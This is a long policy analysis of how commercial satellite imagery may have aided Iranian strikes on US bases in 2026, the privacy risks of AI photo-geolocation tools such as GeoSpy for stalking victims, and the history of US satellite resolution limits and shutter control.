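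On 8 May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms. The US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses Chang Guang, the Jilin-1 operator, of photographing American and allied bases to meet Iranian requests, and The Earth Eye of providing satellite images to Iran during the war. It accuses MizarVision of publishing open-source images of American military activity. The department nevertheless sanctioned MizarVision under a clause about services and assistance to Iran in the use of arms, treating public posts as help to Iran. Newspapers also publish annotated images of military bases, so reporters have some reason to watch how broadly officials apply that clause.

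China's foreign ministry had told the ABC that the images came from open sources and that publishing them was routine market practice. China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* predicts that the sanctions will have little effect. Chang Guang's record supports that prediction. The firm had been under American sanctions since December 2023 and, if the State Department is right, still photographed bases for Iran.

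### Which posted sites Iran hit

The DIA source's argument from the pattern of strikes can be partly checked, because two news organisations have mapped the damage. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026) carries a Washington Post analysis that covers 15 American sites, using satellite images up to 14 April. Ynet's *First the radars, then the rest* (2026) carries an Associated Press (AP) analysis that runs through August and counts more than 115 strikes at 26 sites. The table compares their findings with the posts for the three bases that MizarVision covered most closely.

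| Base | What MizarVision posted | What Iran hit | How else Iran could have known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prince Sultan, Saudi Arabia | Patriot launchers on 24 February; tankers and E-3s that week | A portable radar early in the war; five tankers by mid-March; an E-3 on 27 March | Iran's own satellite passes in March; reported Russian images; one E-3 parked repeatedly in the same spot |
| Muwaffaq Salti, Jordan | THAAD radar and launchers before the war | A portable radar early in the war; other THAAD equipment; troop housing in July | Iran's own satellite passes in March; labels on public maps |
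| Al Udeid, Qatar | Aircraft before the war; Patriot positions on 28 February | Two satellite communications sites | Labels on public maps; the sites do not move |

The evidence from Jordan best supports the DIA source's account. MizarVision marked a THAAD radar there just before the war, and Iran hit a portable radar at the base early on. THAAD radars travel on trailers. The AP found that Iran targeted radars first, so it evidently knew where several of them were. The evidence from Prince Sultan is weaker, because the E-3 was hit a month after the February posts, and an image that old could not show where the plane would be. The evidence on the Patriots is weaker still. Press accounts of MizarVision's posts mention batteries at Prince Sultan, Al Udeid and Ovda, while the Post found damaged Patriot equipment at two bases in Bahrain and one in Kuwait. MizarVision may have marked those as well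 in posts that the press did not describe, and the Post's count is incomplete. Even so, the sites MizarVision marked match the sites Iran hit less closely than the DIA source's account suggests.

### What Iran had from elsewhere

Iran had a source of pictures besides social media. In September 2024, according to leaked Iranian military documents that the Financial Times examined, the Guard agreed to pay about 250 million renminbi ($36.6 million) for control of TEE-01B, a satellite already in orbit. Earth Eye had built it and launched it from China, though Ifri (2026), a French research institute, names Chang Guang as the builder. The satellite takes images at a resolution of roughly half a metre, sharp enough to identify aircraft. Another Chinese company, Emposat, lets the Guard control the satellite through ground stations outside Iran, which the United States and Israel can't easily bomb.

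The documents list coordinates with times. TEE-01B photographed Prince Sultan on 13, 14 and 15 March, and on 14 March President Trump confirmed that Iran had hit American planes there. The satellite also covered Muwaffaq Salti and places near the Fifth Fleet's base in Bahrain around the time of attacks that the Guard claimed. This evidence is much more direct than that about MizarVision, because the Guard itself chose what to photograph, and the sequence of images is consistent with the Guard looking for targets and then checking the damage. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, told the newspaper that Iran also had people on the ground watching American bases.

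Iran may not have needed even TEE-01B as badly as that account implies. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* points to Khayyam, a satellite Russia built and launched for Iran in 2022, whose published images suggest a resolution of 0.7 m. Extra sources would still have helped, because two satellites leave gaps between passes and Khayyam could not send images straight to Iran once the receiving stations were gone.

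Russia probably gave Iran satellite images. Reuters saw a Ukrainian intelligence assessment that Russian satellites had surveyed the Middle East at least 24 times between 21 and 31 March. Five of the surveys covered King Khalid Military City in Saudi Arabia, apparently to look for THAAD equipment. According to the assessment, a Russian satellite also photographed Prince Sultan Air Base days before the strike that hit the E-3, and again on 28 March, the day after the strike. Reuters could not confirm the assessment, and Ukraine has an interest in tying Russia to attacks on Americans. But a regional security source confirmed that the satellite had photographed Prince Sultan, and both that source and a Western military source said Russia had shared images with Iran.

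The deadliest case came after the April ceasefire, when Iranian missiles hit housing at Muwaffaq Salti on 17 July and killed three American soldiers. Ynet's *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on US troops* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report in which American officials said that Iran had obtained high-resolution images of the base from Chinese sources before and after the attack. The officials called this the clearest evidence so far that Chinese support had cost American lives. They did not name the suppliers or accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement, and Beijing rejected the allegation. Iran published sharp pictures of the damage within three days, so it plainly had a good source. By then Planet had been withholding its images of the region for months. Analysts told the Journal that Chinese images were probably only part of the intelligence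 Iran had.

The Trump administration has made differing statements about how much this matters. The State Department said in May that images of American facilities threatened troops. Earlier, a White House spokeswoman had told Reuters that no outside support was affecting the operation's success, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had called Russian help insignificant. Both positions can be true, since an image can help kill three people without changing the course of a war, but the commander responsible for those people will still want it withheld.

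### Whether Western images reached Iran

American limits on American companies would help only if some of the pictures came from those companies. Some of MizarVision's posts seem to contain Western images. The Inquirer reported that they appeared to include material from Vantor and Airbus, and that Chinese state media had earlier described the firm as using Planet's. On 26 February a group of Chinese scholars and former officers who study the South China Sea said that satellite orbits showed most of the originals to be American or European. The method is sound in principle, because orbits are public and anyone who can work out when a picture was taken can list the satellites that were overhead. But the group also had a motive to say that the pictures were not Chinese.

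In April Moolenaar's committee used a simulation to argue that Airbus had very likely taken images of American forces that MizarVision then published. Even a perfect simulation would show only which satellite took the images. The newsletter Pekingnology points out that a Chinese firm can buy, license, scrape or repackage Western satellite images. The images could therefore have reached MizarVision through a reseller without Airbus knowing. Airbus did not answer the Inquirer, but it told CJR that it complies with all sanctions and export controls.

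The American companies denied any part in it. Vantor said it sells nothing to Chinese entities. Planet said MizarVision was not a customer and that it had found none of its own satellites' images among those posted during the war. A person in China who knows the platform told the Inquirer that MizarVision had no real-time access to American images. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute understood that MizarVision bought many of its pictures from operators such as the Jilin fleet's.

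CJR concluded in May that there was no evidence of Iranian forces using images from any American vendor. That finding is compatible with the committee's claim, because Airbus is not American, and with the DIA assessment, which concerns what MizarVision published, regardless of whose satellite took the picture. Officials can fairly reply that Planet began holding images back on 6 March, so the lack of evidence may partly reflect the limits they want to keep. But Planet's pictures were on sale to its customers during the first week of the war, and nobody has shown that any reached Iran then either.

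### Ukraine, the Red Sea and Popasna

In 2024 The Atlantic reported that customers had repeatedly ordered satellite pictures of an airfield near Myrhorod, in central Ukraine, in the days before Russian missiles hit it on 2 April 2022. Ukrainian officers suspected that Russia was buying through intermediaries. The pattern is worrying because few people have a reason to want many pictures of a provincial airfield in one week, but news organisations, analysts and friendly governments were all buying images of Ukraine that spring. The order records could settle the matter, but only the companies and their regulators can see them. In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory, according to CJR.

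In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chang Guang had given satellite images to the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, to help them target American warships and international shipping in the Red Sea. The State Department made the same charge that year and repeated it in the May 2026 sanctions. Chang Guang denied it. The department has not published the images or the orders, so outsiders cannot check the charge. An image would also have to be very recent to be useful against a ship, because a ship at 20 knots covers 37 km in an hour and could be almost 900 km away after a day. To aim at a moving ship, the Houthis would have needed a second source, such as the ship's own position broadcasts or a drone.

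Photographs taken on the ground can reveal more than satellite images. In August 2022 a Russian war reporter posted pictures from a base of the Wagner mercenary group in Popasna, an occupied town in eastern Ukraine. One showed a sign with the street address. Within days Ukrainian rockets destroyed the building, and the Ukrainian governor of the region confirmed the strike. Ukraine may already have had the address from an informant, but anyone could have found it in the picture with almost no skill and without a satellite or an AI model. Limits on satellite companies would not have stopped the reporter from posting it. The usual remedy is to forbid soldiers and their guests to post.

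### Fixed bases and moving targets

Skeptics of the officials' case reply that American bases in the Gulf are old, huge and publicly known. Vandermeersch (2026), in *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, examined four of the hardest-hit bases for Bellingcat and found public Google Maps labels inside all of them. At Camp Buehring in Kuwait, the labels marked the main headquarters, a gym and a self-help facility, all of which Iran destroyed. Vandermeersch confirmed the headquarters by matching its flagpoles to a photograph published by the US military. Google's reviews showed when the gym was busiest. Experts told Bellingcat that such details could have informed Iran's choice of targets, but that Iran had other intelligence too. The gym could be found without help from a satellite company, and governments can ask Google to blur or remove sensitive information.

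Of the 228 items that the Post found damaged or destroyed, 217, or about 95 per cent, were structures, which an old image or a public map could have located. The other 11 were pieces of equipment, including some of the most valuable things that Iran hit. The count probably overstates the share of structures, because a burnt building stays in the pictures while a crew can tow away a damaged radar. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told the newspaper that American planners had underestimated how much Iran already knew about fixed infrastructure.

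Fresh images matter most for targets that can move, such as aircraft, portable radars and launchers, but the defender has to move them. The Post found that the E-3 at Prince Sultan appeared to have stood repeatedly on the same unprotected taxiway, which made it about as easy to find as a fixed target. Asked on 31 March about adversaries passing intelligence to Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "ultimately we move things around". Moving them works if the enemy's images are days old, and this is the soundest argument for a short delay on sales. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, who opposed withholding images indefinitely, told CJR that adversaries should not be able to use commercial imagery for targeting. He thought a two-week delay solved that problem.

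Recent images may also show where people have moved. Commanders sent most personnel out of range at the start of the war, and Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, told the Post that commanders might have made emptied parts of bases look occupied to draw Iranian fire. An old map would lead Iran to such a decoy, but a picture from the morning of an attack might expose it by showing no vehicles outside the barracks and a full car park at a hotel in town.

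## Privacy advocates who want models kept from locating people

An army can forbid its soldiers to post pictures from a base and move them if somebody does. Private individuals have no such protection, and most don't know they might need it. Privacy International, a London charity that campaigns against surveillance, published *Nowhere to Hide?* in February 2026 with researchers from the University of Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, funded the project.

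Privacy advocates object mainly that people are located without their consent. Someone who posts a picture of breakfast on a balcony has chosen to show the breakfast and perhaps the view. For years the standard advice was to switch off location tags, and a person who did so could reasonably think their address was safe. But a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, can work out a location without the tags, so the picture becomes a record of where the person was that they never agreed to give.

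Taylor could do this by hand in Brussels, but few people would spend two hours on a stranger's holiday album. Privacy lawyers call this protection practical obscurity, meaning that the information is public but getting it takes so much work that hardly anybody does. A model removes most of that work. *Nowhere to Hide?* covers use by both experts and the public, and the public is by far the larger group.

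*Not Where You Think* (2026) argues that an attacker no longer needs specialised software to locate a photograph, because general-purpose models can combine ordinary visual clues with geographic knowledge. The researchers collected 525 everyday photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks, GPS data and anything that directly gave the place away. They found signs that removing landmarks from a picture fails to hide where it was taken when a model can combine several weaker clues into a confident answer. But when Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested models on 52 unpublished photos for Bellingcat, in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, the best placed only just over half within 25 km.

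### What several posts give away together

A guess that is 25 km out won't identify someone's home, but most people who post one picture post hundreds. Details that are harmless alone may together narrow down a home or workplace. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) gives the example of a screenshot of a late delivery with a sliver of map in it, a favourite snack shop, and a station that the person passes on the way home. Some platforms also show the city or region from which a user connects.

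Clues from several posts can together narrow a search to a few homes. Suppose a city has a million homes and each of three clues fits one home in fifty. One clue leaves 20,000 homes, two leave 400 and three leave eight. Real clues overlap, since a snack shop and the station beside it point to much the same streets, so the number falls more slowly, but it still falls with every post. Repeated places also reveal a routine. A stranger who sees the same café in a person's posts every Tuesday morning can predict where that person will be next Tuesday.

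This makes it very hard for people to protect themselves by checking each picture before they post it, because they would have to consider it together with everything they had posted before and whatever their friends had posted of them. It used to be tedious for an outsider to examine all of those posts together. An AI agent that can read a whole account and search maps removes that tedium, which is why researchers now study entire accounts as well as single photographs.

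### Stalkers, states and platforms

The best-known case of a stalker locating someone from photographs involved no AI. On 17 September 2019 Tokyo police arrested Hibiki Sato, a 26-year-old fan of a young pop singer. Police confirmed the arrest but declined to discuss the investigation (Euronews, 2019), and his method became known through the Japanese press. South China Morning Post's *Japanese sex pest jailed for stalking pop idol Ena Matsuoka* cites a newspaper report that Sato told police he had enlarged photos the singer posted until he could see scenery reflected in her eyes, then compared it with Google Street View to identify the railway station nearest her home. Sato did not contest the facts in court, and the judge sentenced him to 30 months in prison.

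Sato identified only the station from the photographs. One night after a concert, he followed the singer from there to her building and assaulted her. A stalker who is willing to wait in the right neighbourhood doesn't need a picture to give an exact address, so a location too imprecise for aiming a missile may be accurate enough for him.

An abusive former partner starts out knowing much more than Sato did. They usually know the victim's relatives, job and habits, so learning the right town may be enough to suggest which cousin has taken her in. Privacy International lists gendered threats as a separate harm.

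Doxxing means publishing someone's address or other private details, usually so that strangers will harass them. A model that locates photographs matters most when the target writes under a false name, because harassers have no real name to look up but may have a photo of the view from the target's desk. A wrong answer can also do harm by sending harassers to the home of someone uninvolved in the dispute.

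Privacy International also warns of authoritarian surveillance and discriminatory policing, and says that people may speak and assemble less freely if any picture can reveal where they are. Locating a photograph of a protest adds little, because the police were probably there, but locating a picture that a protester posts from a kitchen that evening could help them find that person. Refugees who share pictures of a new home with friends through a public account face a similar risk, because the government they fled can see the pictures too. Gulf states arrested people over pictures during the 2026 war, though there is no evidence that a model helped.

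Social media companies could infer locations on a far larger scale than any stalker, because they could run a model over every picture they hold, including those uploaded ten years ago, when no software could have located them. Privacy International says that platforms and other companies might make money from location data inferred this way, but it doesn't accuse any company of doing so. Platforms already learn a good deal about location from users' connections and phones, so they would gain most from pictures whose owners had switched off other sources of location data.

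Other risks on Privacy International's list come from the model itself. A model may memorise some of its training pictures and leak details of them. An outsider may be able to test whether a particular picture was in the training data (membership inference) or partly reconstruct pictures from the finished model (model inversion). The list also includes biases in the training data, which could leave people in heavily photographed places more exposed and people elsewhere more likely to suffer from a wrong guess. Researchers do study these risks, but a correct location is a much greater danger to a person hiding from an ex-husband.

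### GeoSpy and its customers

GeoSpy, a tool from the Boston company Graylark Technologies, locates photographs from features such as plants, buildings and soil. Graylark trained it on millions of images and kept it open to the public for months. In January 2025 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use* revealed that some users had asked for help with stalking specific women. The company's founder had objected strongly to these requests, and he closed public access after 404 Media contacted him.

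The requests are the best evidence that some people want to use such a tool for stalking, but they don't show that anybody succeeded. Heise's *Graylark closes public access to AI tool for geolocation* says that GeoSpy could then identify the city or area where a photograph was taken, but not the street. That might have been enough for somebody like Sato, but most users would have needed to do a lot more work to find someone's home.

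In October 2024 an official in the robbery and homicide division of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) wrote to Graylark, "Let's start with one seat/license (me)". 404 Media's *LAPD Eyes ‘GeoSpy’, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* (Cox, 2025) published the email, which it had obtained through a public records request, and reported that a licence cost $5,000 a year for 350 searches, or about $14 a search. 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* later confirmed that the LAPD and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office had bought access. An internal Miami-Dade email said early tests showed promise for developing leads.

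The founder had also shared a video about using the tool in relation to undocumented immigrants in sanctuary cities, particularly Los Angeles. Sanctuary cities limit their cooperation with federal immigration officers. Privacy advocates often warn that a tool bought for murder cases will end up in immigration enforcement, and in this case the company itself had advertised that use.

Cox (2026) reported in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses* that police officers can use GeoSpy, now called Raven, to find the home where someone took an indoor photo. TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026) describes a demonstration using a photo of a washing machine and dryer. Raven looks for distinctive details in the photo and matches them to pictures of the same property in online listings, even if those show the room differently. The results quoted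 listings on Airbnb and Vrbo, and another demonstration seemed to use Zillow. Airbnb said it was reviewing the matter, and Zillow said its terms forbid such copying of listings.

Raven therefore appears to cover only homes that somebody has advertised, and a family that has never let or sold its house online is probably out of reach for now. Graylark's chief executive, Daniel Heinen, argues that traffickers use short-term rentals, so a match can turn an unidentified room into a lead for investigators to verify. This is a strong argument, because a photograph of a victim in a hotel-like bedroom may be all that the police have. But people fleeing a violent partner may also stay in a short-term rental, and a picture taken there would be just as easy to match.

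Graylark now sells only to businesses and government agencies, which excludes most of the people who asked for help in 2025 but not stalkers who are police officers. TechSpot notes that dozens of American officers are accused of using licence-plate readers to stalk women. Those systems were also for police use only, so the advocates have good reason to ask for logs and outside audits of Raven searches.

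### The ChatGPT craze of April 2025

Three months after GeoSpy closed to the public, OpenAI gave everyone access to a similar ability in its models o3 and o4-mini, which could crop, rotate and zoom in on an uploaded picture while they worked on it. TechSpot reported at the time that people were uploading restaurant menus and selfies and telling o3 to imagine it was playing GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of Google Street View pictures. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave o3 a photograph of a beach, and it correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California.

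Most users were doing it for fun, and a lucky guess about one beach proves little about accuracy. The episode mattered because OpenAI hadn't set out to build a tracking tool. The ability came with a general improvement in reasoning about images, so every user of the new models got it at once, without applying for a licence. Piper wrote in Vox about how easily someone could now stalk a person from their social media photos.

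PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025) reprints OpenAI's response to such worries. The company said it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, that its safeguards should stop them from identifying private individuals in images, and that it acted against abuse. PetaPixel objected that this didn't directly address the problem, and it was right, because a stalker already knows who is in the picture and wants to know where it was taken.

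Some coverage used weak examples of harm. Cloudwards' *Viral ChatGPT Photo Geolocation Game Raises Privacy and Safety Concerns* mentions a Japanese influencer who was stabbed to death while livestreaming in Tokyo on 11 March 2025. The suspect was someone she owed money. The killing happened about a month before o3 came out, and Cloudwards doesn't say that any AI tool played a part.

### Is there a known victim?

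No publicly reported court case or police report from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a stalker locating a victim with a model. The nearest case, from Florida, did not involve locating the victim this way. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by USA Today, describes a 25-year-old who began writing to ChatGPT about a break-up in March 2026. He mentioned his former girlfriend's interests and the places she often went. His messages soon turned into threats to rape and kill her, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which it seldom does with its users.

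In May federal agents passed two months of his messages to the Palm Beach County sheriff, whose officers arrested him. He had also been harassing the woman from phone numbers he generated with various apps. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports that he pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation and no prison term. The man didn't need a model to find the woman, and the company that ran the model alerted the police.

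A stalker's use of AI to find someone from a photograph could easily go unnoticed. Police had the Florida man's messages only because he had written openly about killing the woman. A stalker who uploads a picture and asks for the street gives a company far less reason to look at his messages. An officer who read the Florida messages said the police file contained only what the man had written, without ChatGPT's replies. If he had uploaded a photograph and asked where she was living, the file would not have shown whether he got an answer.

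Victims are also unlikely to know whether a stalker used a model to find them. Someone who finds a tracker under a car can hand it to the police, but a photograph search leaves the victim nothing to find. Prosecutors can convict a stalker of going to an address without proving how he found it, and if he pleads guilty, there is no trial at which his method might come out. Some models can also run on a person's own computer, so there may be no company with a record of the search to hand over.

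For these reasons, the lack of cases is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, but it is still some evidence. Lawyers already use ChatGPT logs as evidence in many court cases, and if models had become a common way to find people, at least a few victims would probably have surfaced in the year and a half or so since the craze. Such use is probably still rare, and the models available in 2025 were worse at this than today's.

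### What stalkers already use

People who doubt the advocates' case say that stalkers rarely need to examine photographs, because most know the victim. A former partner may still share a phone plan, a photo album or a car with her, and can hide a tracking device in her bag. Any of these gives a live position, which is more useful than a model's guess about where she was last weekend.

Police experience supports the first part of this. In August 2026, police in Kent, Washington, arrested a 25-year-old for allegedly stalking a woman he had never met. *On social media, he saw a woman he’d never met* (Komando, 2026) reports that police said most stalking cases follow a bad break-up, but this one did not. That is one department's impression, without a percentage, but officers who deal with these cases would notice if strangers made up most of them.

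Strangers can also find someone's home without AI. Five days before the Kent arrest, police in Batavia, Illinois, caught a 27-year-old outside a woman's window at 2:39 in the morning. They said that he had seen her on social media and then "researched them and found their address". He could have used a map, an AI model or a website that sells addresses, but the report doesn't mention AI. Komando points to people-search sites, which sell a file with someone's name, home address, phone number and relatives for as little as 95 cents. The article's sponsor sells a service that removes people from such sites, so there was a reason to stress them, but the files are certainly on sale. An American regulator proposed a rule to stop data brokers from selling to stalkers, but the government withdrew it in 2025.

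Police and companies have an even better source in phone location data. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) describes a surveillance system that uses location data from phone apps and advertising to monitor hundreds of millions of people. Uren, in *It Is Time to Ban Sale of Precise Geolocation*, argues that such data is easy to obtain and that the United States should restrict its collection and sale. A government that can buy a record of a phone's movements gains little from guessing where its owner's photographs were taken. If the aim is to protect the most people from being followed, a law against selling addresses and phone locations would probably do more than restricting models.

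But each of these methods fails for some people. A people-search site helps only if the searcher knows the person's name and the site has a current address. Someone has to get close to a car or bag to plant a tracker, and a shared account can be closed. Photographs can still be used to find a person who posts under a false name, or one who has left a partner, replaced her phone and moved to an address no broker has listed yet. These people are far fewer than stalking victims overall, but they include many of those who would be in most danger if found.

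Komando advises readers to make their profiles private and to post pictures from places they visit often only after leaving. Both steps would hinder someone using a model as much as someone using a map. Neither helps with pictures that friends post or that somebody has already saved.

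## Satellite resolution limits and the argument that foreign suppliers defeat them

Opponents of limits on satellite images reason much like people who doubt that restricting models would protect stalking victims. They argue that if a customer can buy an equivalent image from a foreign firm, a situation trade lawyers call foreign availability, a limit on American companies costs them the sale and protects nobody. The US government adopted this argument as policy in 2020. *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) sets out the reasoning. It was issued by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which licenses private imaging satellites for the Commerce Department.

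At the time, American radar companies could not take images finer than 0.5 m, while some foreign competitors sold them at 0.24 m. An army worried about radar images already had to hide from the sharper foreign ones, so the American limit gave it no extra protection. Relaxing the limit to 0.24 m would only have let American companies match those competitors, and a foreign firm could then have won their customers by selling sharper images.

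According to NOAA, no private company had an imaging satellite in 1992, but by 2006 there were 25 American licences and about 29 foreign systems. By 2020 there were 73 American licences, and foreign operators had launched or planned more than 250 systems since 2006.

According to NOAA, strict American rules had arguably driven some companies to set up abroad. Washington can't give orders to those companies in a war. On this view, loose rules in peacetime give the government more power in a crisis, because an order to American companies hides the most when only they have the best images. The Office of Space Commerce's *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs Briefing to ACES* (2024) recalls that officials hoped to issue as many licences as possible for images that only American companies could supply.

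The argument that foreign suppliers defeat resolution limits is strong, but a limit can work for years before a foreign firm catches up. The United States has tried enough limits since the 1990s to show how long that takes.

### The 1992 Act and the 1994 directive

The Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for authorising and supervising what their companies do in space. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 gave the Commerce Secretary the power to license and supervise private imaging satellites. Licensed companies must preserve national security and offer any government the images of its own territory on reasonable terms. The limits on resolution came later, mostly through conditions that government departments settled among themselves for each licence, without public comment.

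On 10 March 1994 the Clinton administration announced that companies could sell satellite images to foreign customers and, in some cases, export the satellites themselves. The reason was largely commercial. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1994) puts the world market at nearly $400 million and predicts more than $2 billion by the turn of the century. A fact sheet from the time, reproduced by SpaceNews, adds that more nations were developing satellites or trying to buy them. So foreign competition was part of the case for selling sharp images from the beginning.

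In return, the government kept a way to stop the sales. According to the IT Law Wiki, the 1994 directive, PDD-23, let the Commerce Secretary limit the collection of images. Under this power, which became known as shutter control, the government can order a licensed company to stop collecting or releasing images of an area.

### The limit on Israel

In 1996 Congress passed the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which Kruczek (2026), in *When Washington Closes the Shutter*, calls the only restriction in American law on images of one particular country. Its text, which Brothers (2020) quotes in *Kyl-Bingaman Update*, allows an American agency to license images of Israel only if they are no more detailed than those already available from commercial sources. The amendment doesn't specify a resolution, so the Commerce Department has to find out what foreign companies sell and set the limit to match. For more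 than two decades it set the limit at 2 m.

Israel argued that the limit kept its enemies from using public images to study sensitive sites. The limit did hide military detail, since a 2 m image is good enough to find a large hangar but too coarse to tell one type of fighter from another. It also hid detail from archaeologists monitoring damage to ancient sites across the Middle East, who had the poorest images for Israel and the Palestinian territories.

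Kruczek writes that by 2012 Airbus and South Korea's KOMPSAT satellites were offering images of Israel finer than 2 m. In 2018 the Commerce Department reviewed the market and kept the limit anyway. It could do so because the licensing rules count images as "available" only if customers can get them readily and consistently. A foreign satellite that could photograph Tel Aviv at 0.7 m didn't count unless its owner regularly sold the pictures.

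In July 2020 the department changed the limit to 0.4 m. By then, according to Kruczek, twelve companies in eight countries were selling images sharper than 2 m. The Commerce Department (2020) found that some foreign satellites could already take images sharper than 0.4 m, or soon would, but that customers could not yet get them consistently. It invited the public to send evidence if that changed. Israel Hayom (2020) reported that an Israeli defence official had warned of a possible security risk. The official had a point about aircraft, because a 0.4 m image is sharp enough to identify the type of a large fighter. But the buyers Israel feared could have bought such images from a foreign company before the change.

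So the limit worked well for about a dozen years after 1999, when Ikonos, the first commercial satellite able to take 1 m images, went into orbit. It stayed in force for roughly eight more years, and if Kruczek's date is right, it mainly held back American companies and their customers during that time.

### Buying every picture of Afghanistan

On 7 October 2001, the day American air strikes began in Afghanistan, the US government's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to all Ikonos images of the country taken after 11 September. Kruczek gives the price as more than $1.9 million for the initial coverage. The government affairs director of Space Imaging, the seller, called the deal "a wonderful business transaction", while Reporters Without Borders called it "disguised censorship".

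The agency did not need to use shutter control. An order might have led to a lawsuit over press freedom, but the company had no reason to sue because it had sold its pictures at a good price. News organisations and aid groups could not buy them while the deal lasted. It lapsed within months, but by then the early phase of the war had passed.

The purchase worked because Ikonos was the only commercial satellite offering 1 m images, and the government could buy all its images of one country for less than the price of many individual weapons. By the time of the Gaza war in 2023, the defence analyst Todd Harrison thought there were too many suppliers for the government to buy everything on the market. Foreign suppliers could also refuse to sell exclusively to the Pentagon, or their own governments could demand a copy after the Pentagon had paid.

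### The half-metre limit and its end in 2014

Elsewhere in the world, American companies could sell ordinary customers optical images no finer than 0.5 m. GeoEye-1, a satellite launched in 2008, recorded images at 0.41 m, and its owner had to blur them before selling them to anyone but the government and a few approved buyers. DigitalGlobe, now called Vantor, asked for a looser limit as foreign competition grew. In June 2014 the Commerce Department let it sell images from its existing satellites at full sharpness. The department also allowed images as fine as 0.25 m, starting six months after the company's next satellite, the 0.31 m WorldView-3, went into service.

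Foreign firms had roughly matched the 0.5 m limit by then but had not beaten it. Airbus could offer 0.3 m images only after it launched its first Pléiades Neo satellites in 2021. Keeping the limit might have kept 0.3 m images off the open market for several more years, though it would also have given Airbus a reason to launch sooner.

Those years would have done little to help an army hide its aircraft, because 0.5 m imagery is already sharp enough to identify a large fighter. They would have hindered investigators more. At 0.5 m, a body lying in a street is about three pixels long and one wide, about half its length in pixels at 0.3 m, so the comparison that fixed the dates of the killings in Bucha would have been much harder to make.

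### Sorting satellites by what others sell

In 2019 the Commerce Department proposed rules that would have classed each satellite as high-risk or low-risk. Companies objected that nearly every commercial system would be classed as high-risk, and some commenters thought the rules could set the industry back by decades. The department dropped the plan, and the rule that took effect on 20 July 2020 instead sorts satellites by whether someone else already offers equivalent images.

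| Tier | Who already offers equivalent images | Shutter control | Other security conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A source outside American licensing, such as a foreign company | No | Only those in every licence |
| 2 | Only companies with American licences | Yes | Owner's consent before taking detailed pictures of another satellite |
| 3 | Nobody | Yes | As for Tier 2, plus temporary conditions written for that satellite system |

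Besides resolution, the comparison in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) covers how often a system takes images, at what local time, in which bands of light, and whether a foreign government restricts the rival's sales. An American fleet that photographs a place every hour could therefore stay in Tier 2 or 3 even if a foreign satellite takes equally sharp pictures once a week. Free public sources can also count as alternatives, so the European Sentinel satellites help determine an American competitor's tier.

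Unless the company requests a change, a satellite can move only to a lower-numbered tier, which has fewer conditions. If a foreign company launches an equally good satellite, officials can move the American system down, but they cannot move it back up if the foreign company later goes bankrupt. They also cannot add new conditions to a licence on their own initiative after issuing it. The limit on Israel applies in all three tiers because Congress wrote it into law.

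The temporary conditions in Tier 3 let the government prepare for new technology before it spreads. The Defense or State Department can ask for a condition lasting up to a year from when officials first get data good enough to judge what the system can do. The condition can run for two further years if the department justifies each extension. After that, only the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State can ask for more time, and must do so personally. Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space policy, told Breaking Defense (2020) that much of the burden had shifted from companies to the national security agencies.

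The three years ended on 19 July 2023, and NOAA removed 39 conditions from the licences of the most advanced American systems. The Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* (2023) reports that all temporary conditions on X-band radar, a short wavelength suited to detailed images, ended that day. Some limits on photographing the same place in quick succession ended too. Companies could now carry out certain types of imaging over more than 99 per cent of the Earth's surface. The excluded area could still be up to 5 million square kilometres, about three times the area of Iran.

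The Secretary of Defense kept a small number of conditions, which he has to justify again every year. Under the older rules, such conditions were permanent unless a company persuaded the government to remove them. The public can't judge most of these decisions, because officials did not publish a detailed list of what they had lifted. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the Pentagon had not made a compelling case for keeping the rest.

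### Which companies the government can order to stop

The regulations call shutter control a "limited-operations directive", and only systems in Tiers 2 and 3 have to obey one. NOAA left Tier 1 out because foreign companies could keep selling the same pictures whatever American companies did. Kruczek writes that Planet agreed to shutter control when it accepted its licence, but the 2020 rule replaced the old licences, so Planet is now subject to it only if its satellites are in Tier 2 or 3.

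An agreement among the departments, printed with the regulations, sets out who can issue an order. The Secretary of Defense decides on national security grounds after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Secretary of State decides on grounds of foreign policy or international obligations. Neither can delegate the decision. The Commerce Department passes the order to the companies at once. If the Commerce Secretary disagrees, the order still takes effect while the dispute goes to the president's national security adviser and, if necessary, to the president. Companies may not appeal on matters involving military or foreign affairs.

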